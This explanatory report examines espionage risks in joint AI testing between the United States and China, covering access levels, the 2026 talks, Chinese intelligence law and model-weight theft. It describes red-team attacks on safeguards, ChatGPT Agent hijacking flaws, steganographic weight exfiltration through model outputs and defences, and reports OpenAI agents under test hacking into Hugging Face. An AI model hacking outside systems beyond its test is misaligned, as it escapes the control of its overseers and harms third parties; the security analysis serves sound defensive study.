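# Spying fears and joint AI testing between rival states

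## What joint testing is, and where the United States and China stand

In joint testing, two or more governments examine advanced AI systems together. They may share their methods, run the same tests, or let each other's testers use the systems. Britain and the United States have worked this way since 2024. The main objection to proposals to extend joint testing to rival states, above all the United States and China, is that a foreign tester may also be a spy. How serious that objection is depends on what the tester handles, which varies greatly between kinds of test. As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had got no further than an American statement that the two sides expect to compare testing methods.

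### Models, weights, queries and tests

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which take in text (often images and computer code too) and produce more of it. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Larger models have hundreds of billions of weights. The developer sets the weights by training, in which a computer works through enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each number a little so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Training costs far more than running the finished model, so most of the value is in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

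A query is one input to a running model, together with the answer that comes back. Most users send their queries over the internet to the developer's computers and have no access to the weights. Developers also add safeguards to a model before they sell it. They train it to refuse certain requests and run separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

A government test targets a particular danger. To test for hacking, the testers write or collect practice problems, such as a deliberately flawed server with a secret file on it. They connect the model to a computer where it can run commands and count how often it reaches the file. For biology, they may ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. They compare the scores with those of earlier models and sometimes with those of human specialists.

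Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the prompts, tools and tuning that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a problem on one bare attempt may solve it with better tools and ten tries. So a low score can mean a weak model or a careless tester, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which.

Safety institutes are the government bodies that do this work. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Institute staff build tests, run them on new models, often before public release, and report what they find to the developer and to their own government. Several other countries have founded institutes, and many of these belong to an international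 network, though some states with strong AI developers are not members.

### Five levels of access

"Letting foreigners test our models" can mean anything from a seminar to handing over the weights. Five levels keep the cases apart.

| Level | What the foreign tester gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | An exchange of methods | American and Chinese officials explain to each other how they judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Neither touches the other's models. |
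| B | The same tests, which each side runs on its own models | Both governments run one agreed set of a hundred hacking problems at home, then swap scores. |
| C | Remote queries to the other side's model | A Chinese tester sends chemistry questions over the internet to an American model that is already on sale. |
| D | Queries to an unreleased model, or to one without its safeguards | British testers question an American model before its launch. |
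| E | Access to internals or weights | An inspector watches the numbers inside the model change as it answers, or receives a copy of the weights. |

At level A the states share only knowledge about testing, and at level B they share only scores. From level C upwards the tester sees the model's answers, and at level D these include answers that no customer could get. Level E exposes the model itself.

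Companies already provide some of this access without any treaty. An ordinary customer has something close to level C access to any model on sale in their country. A developer that publishes its weights, as several Chinese companies do, gives everyone level E access, which is how CAISI could test Chinese models without China's help. The levels therefore matter most for models that a developer keeps closed or has not yet released.

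### The o1 test

The best-known joint test between allies was of o1, a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. The British and American governments had agreed in April of that year to develop tests together, and in August OpenAI had agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Both countries' institutes were able to query o1 before the launch, while OpenAI kept the weights. They ran separate but coordinated tests in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. OpenAI received the findings before it released the model, and the institutes published them on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024). The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

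The American team gave o1 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best of the earlier models used for comparison. The British team used its own set of 47, some of them private, and o1 did worse than the best earlier model on the problems the team rated as apprentice level. The results are compatible because the problems differed. But two friendly governments testing the same model would have given different answers about whether it was a better hacker than its predecessors, and a government with only one of the two reports would not have known that the answers differed.

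This was cross-border testing at level D on the scale above, since British government employees queried an unreleased American product. The company, not the US government, gave them access. A Chinese tester would also need the company's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

Testers have since put more effort into attacking safeguards, as well as measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the company gave the British institute versions of its models that do not refuse requests, non-public prototypes of safeguards, and access to the reasoning of its misuse monitor. The British team sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI's staff found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking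 the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

That test is much more useful than the December 2024 one, but it would be much harder to offer to a rival because it produces a list of working ways to get past a company's defences.

### Why rivals might want to test together

The reason officials give most often is that the dangers cross borders. A model that helps an amateur break into a hospital network can be used against hospitals in any country, so each government gains if the other catches the problem before release. Xi Jinping made roughly this argument when he met Donald Trump in November. According to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

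Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has a more concrete worry, which is that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models. In an interview reported in Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026), he concluded that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead, though the same danger can also be used to argue for cooperation.

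Rival states also have reason to test jointly because they distrust each other. Each side's companies and officials make claims about how safe their models are, and the other side has little cause to believe them. Outsiders who ask the questions and read the answers themselves depend less on those claims. This only works from level C upwards, though. At level B, a government that wanted to hide an ability could run the agreed tests with poor elicitation, or on a weaker model than its best, and send over scores that look honest. The easy and safe levels therefore do least to address distrust, the motive most particular to rivals.

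Joint testing can also reduce duplicated work. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists, secure facilities and months of effort, and two institutes can save some of that by pooling their designs. This argument is strong among allies but weaker between rivals, because a government that distrusted a borrowed test would want to rebuild it anyway, and because a test loses its value if the other side's developers can train their models on the questions. Still, even mutually suspicious governments could usefully tell each other which kinds of test have turned out to be misleading, which is level A cooperation and requires very little.

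Another motive for safety talks, which official communiqués tend to leave out, is to learn about the other country. Former American officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. These officials hope to gain the same kind of information that critics in Washington fear Beijing would get. Presumably someone in Beijing has also argued for talks on these grounds.

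### The talks of 2026

The two governments held one official round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no regular series followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start again. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent said in mid-September, before a weekend of trade negotiations, that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". On Sunday 20 September, in Manhattan, he proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

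It accepted within the week, at least in outline. When Xi visited the White House in late September, the two leaders agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply that the talks are about a future technology.

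A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something Washington was about to propose. The leaders may have agreed that a channel should exist and left its workings for later. Whether such a channel is effective depends on details like what counts as an incident, who calls whom, and how soon, and neither government has published these.

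A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, quoted on 24 September in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said that the first session took place within the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations and that follow-up would stay within that mechanism. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, chaired the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Both men run economic policy. The US officials who test models work for the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, with whom Bessent had voiced differences over chip restrictions. A technical exchange is still possible, and using a trade channel helps because both governments keep it open for other reasons, but any discussion of testing methods would go through officials who mainly handle tariffs.

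The clearest public statement on testing came in a speech that Bessent gave to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) noted that the Treasury released the text as prepared for delivery. In the passage on AI, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, whereas on testing he said that they "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

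Bessent had said that the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The leaders met there on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. The result Bessent announced on television the next day was on a different subject. He said both presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

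Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI has little detail behind it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but it named no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It resembles the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can make such a promise without letting anyone inspect their systems, so it is a poor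 guide to whether they would accept testing. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), but testing was not among the reported results.

UDN reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and that both governments had confirmed the date but were still working out the agenda and participants. By early December there was no public confirmation that the session had taken place.

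### Which level the agreed steps reach

The agreed steps are modest on the A-to-E scale. The incident channel is not on the scale because reporting an accident does not let anyone test anything. The exchange of best practices would be level A, but so far it rests on an American official's expectation. Chinese statements about the dialogue have covered risks, benefits and continued communication, but not tests before release. Neither side has publicly proposed level B, and there is no public record of a joint US–China test at level C or above on any model, released or not.

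Level A, an exchange of testing methods, would require little of either government, and it suits current politics because it binds neither side. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and at the APEC summit he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". But because the exchange would be non-binding, it would not help either side check the other's claims about its models.

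Three days before the planned November session, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in which he argued that the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would still be level A, but it could help the two countries reach level B, because two governments that both require tests before release would have results to compare.

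Trade policy is moving in the opposite direction. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again in mid-November. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reported on 4 December that the new restrictions stop Chinese companies from renting high-end AI chips remotely in third countries. Beijing responded by complaining of a "technological iron curtain". It has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking.

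The Chinese proposal may matter more for joint testing than the American chip rules, since hacking tools are among the first things a foreign tester would want to examine. If the controls cover remote use, an American institute might need an export licence from Beijing before it could query such a model. Washington has already decided that the remote use of chips needs controlling, and it could easily decide the same about models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

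## The case against letting a rival's testers in

An exchange of advice on testing methods, which is as much as Washington has said it expects, would not put anyone in front of the other side's models. The objection to going further is that a Chinese tester who questions an American model could be spying with the host's permission. That sentence packs together several separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. The full argument has five premises:

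1. What the testers see can reach their state's intelligence services.
2. Access exposes something valuable.
3. The rival could not get the same thing as cheaply another way.
4. No arrangement would cut the exposure enough and still leave a useful test.
5. The exposure that remains outweighs the safety gained.

If all five hold, the host should turn the testers away. The argument applies to any host country, so a Chinese official could use it against American testers.

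The argument for turning testers away fails if any of its premises is false. Testers who could keep what they saw from their own government would leak nothing, and a leak of worthless material would do no harm. Refusing access also protects very little if the rival can buy the same access. The harm depends on the test's marginal intelligence value, meaning what the rival learns from it beyond what it would learn anyway through spying, purchase or publication. If inspection rules could hide the host's secrets without weakening the test, the host could adopt them and let the testers in. Even a valuable leak that nobody can prevent might be worth accepting if the test caught a model that would have helped someone make a pathogen.

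Most of the premises are matters of degree, and a rough formula shows how they combine. Let p be the chance that what the testers see reaches their intelligence services, v the harm to the host if it does, and w the part of that harm that would happen anyway because the rival can get the same thing elsewhere. Let r be the share of the exposure that precautions remove, and s the safety gained from the test. The host should refuse if p × (v − w) × (1 − r) is greater than s. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula cannot decide a real case. But it does show that proving beyond doubt that Chinese testers report to their government would settle only p. Premise 4 is hard to judge because strict precautions can spoil a test, so raising r can lower s.

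The access level changes which premise is easiest to attack. At levels A and B, governments exchange methods or scores, so premise 1 is true by design because officials receive the material. It is doubtful, though, that the material is worth much to a spy. Premise 3 is weak at level C, because the tester queries a model that is usually on sale already, and a foreign intelligence service can open an account through a third country. Premises 2 and 3 are much stronger at level D, where the tester gets answers that no customer can buy. At level E, nobody disputes that the weights of a closed model are valuable, and the disagreement is about whether any precaution is good enough.

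Premise 5 applies at every level, and American critics of Chinese AI sometimes supply evidence against the premise. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and it worked. The committee also found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It meant this as a reason for distrust, but the finding is also a reason to want deeper tests. Some of those would need the Chinese developer's help, because published weights do not come with an account of how the developer trained them.

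### What a tester could take or damage

Premise 2 covers five harms. A tester with access to the weights could steal them. A tester with enough answers could use them to train a copy of the model. The NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA say Chinese companies already do this to American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Beijing calls such accusations unfounded, according to *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Testers could also map what the host's models can and cannot do, even from scores alone. They could tamper with the host's systems. The last harm falls on the testers, who may have to show the host questions that reveal what their own government knows about weapons or hacking.

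Tampering differs from the other four because the tester leaves something behind. It is also possible at lower levels of access than one might expect. Under a level B arrangement, for example, one government might write a hacking test that the other runs at home. Because the test is a package of software, the host would be running a rival's code close to its best model, which gives a hostile tester a way in.

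At levels C and D, testers send queries from outside, which does not change the weights, but they may find a security hole and keep quiet about it. CAISI's staff told OpenAI about the two holes they found in ChatGPT Agent, but a rival's testers could report one and keep the other for later use. At level E, testers may tune the model to get its best performance. This changes the weights of their copy, so the host has to make sure that copy never goes back into service.

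The host can defend against tampering better than against leaks. Its engineers can read the tester's code, run it on an isolated machine and wipe the machine afterwards, but they can't stop testers from remembering what they saw. The engineers could still miss a backdoor (a concealed way in) that a skilled programmer has hidden in a large package, and a test before release may not leave time to read every line.

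### Which joint work is easier between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered a wider range of joint work than testing. They identified four risks:

- Joint work could advance AI in general, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could improve the rival's abilities relative to one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology.
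- It could give someone who wants to do harm an opportunity.

Both sides share in general AI progress, so it is not an espionage problem. Theft and copying can help the rival gain relative to the other side, tampering is an opportunity for harm, and a tester's knowledge of weapons is sensitive information.

Bucknall and colleagues then applied the four risks to verification research, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judged that verification research and protocols are easier areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written best practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and infrastructure means shared computers and software.

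They favoured verification because an inspector who confirms a claim need not discover anything new. They compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly over and photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are even less likely to leak secrets, because the two sides write down what both already know and nobody touches a system. Rivals have shared safety knowledge of this modest kind before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The remaining danger with protocols is that governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests.

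Methods that draw out a model's abilities in a test also work in ordinary use. Researchers found that the instruction to "think step by step" made language models much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions. A government that shares its best elicitation methods may therefore be improving its rival's models. A reliable measure of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build it. Hacking tests may draw on secret knowledge, and joint testing can require privileged access that a hostile partner could use to compromise the test systems or the models. The main concern with shared infrastructure is that it has many uses. A partner could use shared computers for harmful work or hide a backdoor in shared software.

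Bucknall and colleagues thought that writing test questions together carries limited risk, and that tests for false or biased output need not reveal anything sensitive. The same goes for general testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute publishes. The researchers did not conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations.

Their ranking is a judgement by 22 authors who reasoned from examples, and it has two limits. They did not try to compare the benefits of the four areas, so the ranking has no bearing on premise 5. Verification research is also easier than verification itself. Two teams can design a check without visiting each other's sites, but carrying it out may put an inspector inside a rival's data centre. The authors note that the inspector could then gather details of the hardware and its vulnerabilities.

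### What Chinese law requires of a tester

American critics usually support premise 1 by citing the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017). Under Article 7, any organisation or citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. Under Article 16, their officers may question people and examine their files, and under Article 17 they may commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings.

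Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, pointed out that the law gives people no stated right to refuse a demand made under it. The law also does not define "intelligence", and it ties the term to a concept of national security that covers almost any subject, including technology. Tanner contrasted this with the detailed definitions and limits in Executive Order 12333, the main American rulebook for intelligence collection.

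Lawyers and China specialists disagree about how much the law requires. The May 2017 draft named enterprises and social groups among those who had to help, but the final version has only "organisations". Tanner saw this as a concession but doubted it would bring much relief in practice. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, thought the change was meant to cover organisations of every kind. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have been meant to require active spying. He noted that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because the penalties are for obstructing intelligence work.

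These writers largely agree about practice, so their disagreement matters less than it seems to. Daum accepted that people would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, described the law as making explicit what Chinese agencies had long done. Carlsson wrote that the duty to help rests more on power relations and custom than on any statute. She added that it extends to Chinese citizens abroad, and that the services can also press people without Chinese citizenship through family or property in China.

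If she is right, a clause exempting testers from Article 7 in a testing agreement would offer little protection. A promise from the officials who run the trade talks also would not bind the army's spies, because the Central Military Commission alone directs military intelligence.

Chinese secrecy rules are a further obstacle to mutual testing. China revised its counterespionage law in 2023, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), the US government's counterintelligence office, warned that the revision expanded the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security. Carlsson reported that Chinese organisations and individuals who hold such information must protect it and are liable if it leaks to foreigners. A Chinese tester could therefore be required to tell the state what an American model can do but forbidden to tell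 Americans what a Chinese model can do. An American tester in China might also worry about the counterespionage law, since it is hard to ask how well a model hacks without asking for data related to national security.

### China's testing bodies

China has no single counterpart to the British or American institute, though the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 during the AI summit in Paris, presents itself as one. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it was a coalition of existing organisations that mainly represented China abroad. As of June 2025 it did not test models and appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish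 which part of the government backed it.

Any testers would come from the staff of its members or of similar bodies. An earlier survey, Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), looked for government-linked institutions that do similar work to safety institutes. The table combines the two studies.

| Body | Work on AI testing | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Runs the Fangsheng platform, which tests models for violent content, gender bias and "public order and morality" | Belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
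| Shanghai AI Lab | Runs OpenCompass, a widely used test platform, and wrote a test set that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Government-backed |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Runs the FlagEval platform and develops large models | Government-backed; on a US trade blacklist |
| Tsinghua University | Policy research and international dialogue more than tests | State university whose senior figures advise the government |
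| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Little connection to AI | Same ministry as CAICT; provides testing services to the military industry |
| Peng Cheng Lab (not a CnAISDA member) | Some safety research; supplies computing power | Close links to the military |

Elmgren and Guest ruled out Peng Cheng Lab as a partner because of its military links and recommended CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab for work on evaluations. CCID's membership of CnAISDA is harder to explain, though Singer and colleagues guessed that CCID might provide administrative support or represent industry.

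Beijing can choose whom it sends, but an American host could not treat any of these bodies as independent of the state. The US Commerce Department already restricts exports to BAAI through its Entity List, the blacklist in the table. CAISI is part of the same department, so it could end up testing alongside an organisation that its own department has sanctioned. Singapore, which is under no such constraint, has worked with BAAI on adversarial tests of AI models.

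### American and British testers

A Chinese developer would have its own reasons to believe premise 1. CAISI's staff are federal employees, and when the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told them to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), cited two former officials who said that the administration had since asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear political influence on its findings, but a foreign developer would have more reason to worry that the findings may go to the president's staff and never be made public.

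The British institute belongs to the science ministry, but it too has links with the security services. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. When ministers renamed it, they said it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 also allows anyone to disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for those agencies' work without breaching a duty of confidence.

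The legal protections that Tanner admired in the American system do little for a Chinese company. Executive Order 12333 limits what agencies may collect and keep about Americans, and American firms can challenge intelligence demands in court, but a Beijing developer has no comparable protection when a US government employee tests its model. American and British agencies also have less need to compel anyone, because the testers already work for the government. Chow reported that former officials valued the AI talks partly for what they would reveal about China, and those officials would presumably value a test even more.

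So premise 1 is true of both sides, but it proves little by itself because it is also true between allies. OpenAI knew that British testers worked for a government with a capable spy agency, and still gave them versions of its models that do not refuse requests. It did so because the company and Washington judged that the benefits outweighed the harm Britain might do with the results.

### Testers who are academics

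One reply to premise 1 is that many likely Chinese testers are professors with no role in intelligence. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action humans were "going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, signed statements with Western scientists warning of extreme risks. People like them have spent years asking for international work on AI safety, and they would damage their own cause by using a test as cover for spying.

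The premise can still hold although they are sincere, because a state can question people who never volunteered to spy for it. Article 16 lets Chinese officers question people and read or collect files, and a Party official heads the professor's university. An intelligence service can also read a university's email without asking anyone, so the professor might never know.

Still, the choice of tester matters for some harms. A professor questioned after a visit can pass on what he remembers and what he wrote down, perhaps a general impression of the model and a few striking answers, which is far less than a full log of ten thousand queries. Tampering must be planned before the test, so pressuring an academic afterwards cannot get a backdoor planted. An intelligence service could still tamper with the laptop he brings, but the host can refuse it and lend him another.

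According to Bucknall and colleagues, governments already advise academics doing research with rival countries to check who their partners are, including their military links and whether they appear on sanctions lists. Such checks help against tampering, but to limit leaks, the host would do better to decide which answers, logs and notes a tester may take home.

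## Could testers steal the model itself?

The worst harm a host has to fear from testers is theft of the model itself, which is far more valuable than a log of its answers. Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of its developer's control without permission. The developer cannot recall the copy, and a thief can run it unmonitored, remove its safeguards with some extra training, and train it further for work the developer would never allow.

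Stealing a model also saves the cost of training it, so the thief pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Using the weights requires knowing the model's architecture, or how its parts connect, but RAND thought a thief might infer that from the weights themselves.

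The loss from a stolen model shrinks over time, because the copy does not improve while the developer releases better models. Weight theft is mostly an American fear, because some Chinese developers already publish their weights. A Chinese company that keeps its best model closed has the same reason to worry.

### Which levels put the weights in reach

Testers have no direct path to the weights at levels A to C. At level B the rival could reach them only through its test software, which the host can read and isolate. At level C the tester could try to hack the developer's servers, but so could anyone with an internet connection.

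Level D changes what the model will say, while the weights stay on the same servers. A model without safeguards may explain how to make a poison, but it can't recite its own weights, much as people can't list the connections in their brains. The danger at this level is the test environment. In a hacking test the model controls a computer, and a careless host might leave that computer connected to something important. In 2026 badly configured tests let AI models reach outside systems, and in one case OpenAI agents under test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A host that invites a rival's testers to run such tests needs a machine with no connection to the servers that hold the weights.

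Theft becomes easy at level E, though much depends on the arrangement. If the tester receives a copy of the weights, the tester already has the model, and only a promise prevents them from passing it on. If the host keeps the weights on its own machines and lets the tester examine the model's internals through a restricted program, the file never leaves those machines. RAND noted that most work with weights doesn't require reading all of them, so developers can build interfaces that resist copying. A host could meet many of a level E tester's requests without handing over the file.

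### What the answers can carry

Access to a model's file matters much more than access to its answers because someone with the file could quickly copy the whole model. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. It would also fit on a pocket-sized drive. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, but RAND estimated that the leading ones of 2024 were terabytes in size.

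If a tester asks ten thousand questions and each answer is a thousand tokens long, the model produces ten million tokens. It picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, and a large vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, so each token carries at most log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits of information. Ten million tokens therefore carry at most 176 million bits, or 22 megabytes, which is about 45,000 times less than the weights. The output of a test a hundred times larger would still be about 450 times too small.

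Ordinary answers never come close to smuggling out even 22 megabytes. That figure assumes that every token is a piece of stolen data, which requires someone to already control the server that runs the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied this attack in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), where an intruder on the server hides pieces of the weights in answers to ordinary users. They estimated that all the weights of a 1-terabyte model could be stolen in about a day from a service that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day.

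One defence uses a second, trusted machine to check whether the model would really have produced each answer. The same prompt and random seed should give almost the same text, so text with a hidden message stands out. In one example, the check increased the time needed to steal the model from one day to more than 200. The experiments used open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the model in the example. The defence offers no protection if the model is intended to reveal its weights.

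An intruder on the server would use the traffic of all the company's customers, to which a tester's 22 megabytes would add almost nothing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper, considers an intruder who already controls the server and can shrink the model file before sending it. Even a copy a tenth of the size would be about 4,500 times too big to fit in the tester's ten million tokens.

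A host can go further and cap the amount of data that leaves the machine. At 1 megabit a second, the 1-terabyte file would take about 93 days to get out, while the tester's ten million tokens would take three minutes. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, and others thought them useless and very disruptive. Disruption is a reasonable concern for a company with millions of customers, but much less so for a joint test, because the host can put the model on a separate machine with only a few users and cap the total at a few dozen megabytes.

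A cap on outgoing data only sets a minimum time for the whole model file to leave by one exit. It does not stop someone from carrying out a drive or stealing a second copy from a less protected machine. It also fails to protect small secrets, because a password or a description of a training trick fits in a few lines. Testers might still use the model's answers to train a model of their own (distillation) or to work out some of the original's parameters (extraction), and neither requires taking out a terabyte of data.

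The cap must also count everything the tester receives. Some interfaces return the model's scores for possible next tokens along with the text. If a tester got all 200,000 scores at every step, at four bytes each, ten million tokens would produce 8 terabytes of scores. That is more data than the model itself contains, so the size of the output would no longer rule out theft, even though the scores are not the weights.

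### Testers in the building

Testers who query a model remotely stay away from the developer's staff and premises. Testers working at level E may have to visit, since a host that refuses to send its weights abroad may ask them to come. Of the 38 ways RAND listed to get at a model's weights, two resemble a testing visit. One involves a vendor with access to sensitive information, and the other involves access approved by the organisation's own leaders.

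A visitor can learn things that don't appear in a model's answers, such as where the servers are, which companies supply the equipment, and who is allowed near the weights. This information isn't the model itself, but it would help a colleague plan a break-in later. Weeks of shared work and dinners on a joint project would also let the visitor build professional relationships with employees. RAND described how intelligence services look for employees with access and often approach them through such relationships, while hiding whom they work for.

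Know-how can leak in the same way, and it takes up far less space than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Better algorithms of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a technique. The experts consulted for the study thought that attackers of every class, from amateurs to the strongest states, could readily exploit human sources. This risk exists even at level A if the officials exchanging methods bring along engineers who talk too freely.

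But spies can meet engineers without a testing agreement. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI's security training includes the story of a spy who brought a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee. The company also tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* that he was 90% confident Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He gave no public evidence, but if he is right, a visiting tester would add little to what Beijing can already do.

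The host can also reduce the risk by holding the test away from its data centre. Testers who work in a rented office, with a few staff who have no access to the weights, learn very little about the data centre. They still meet some employees, whom the host would have to warn about what to expect.

### How well developers guard their weights

How much a tester's access would add to the risk of theft depends on the developer's existing defences. RAND's 2024 study, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and set out a matching security level for each.

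| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that would affect a visiting tester |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Guarded data centres; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; a programme to catch insiders |
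| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on an isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Each security level includes the measures of those below it. In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur attacking a target with only basic security would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs AI models. The most capable states would have more than an 80% chance against the same target.

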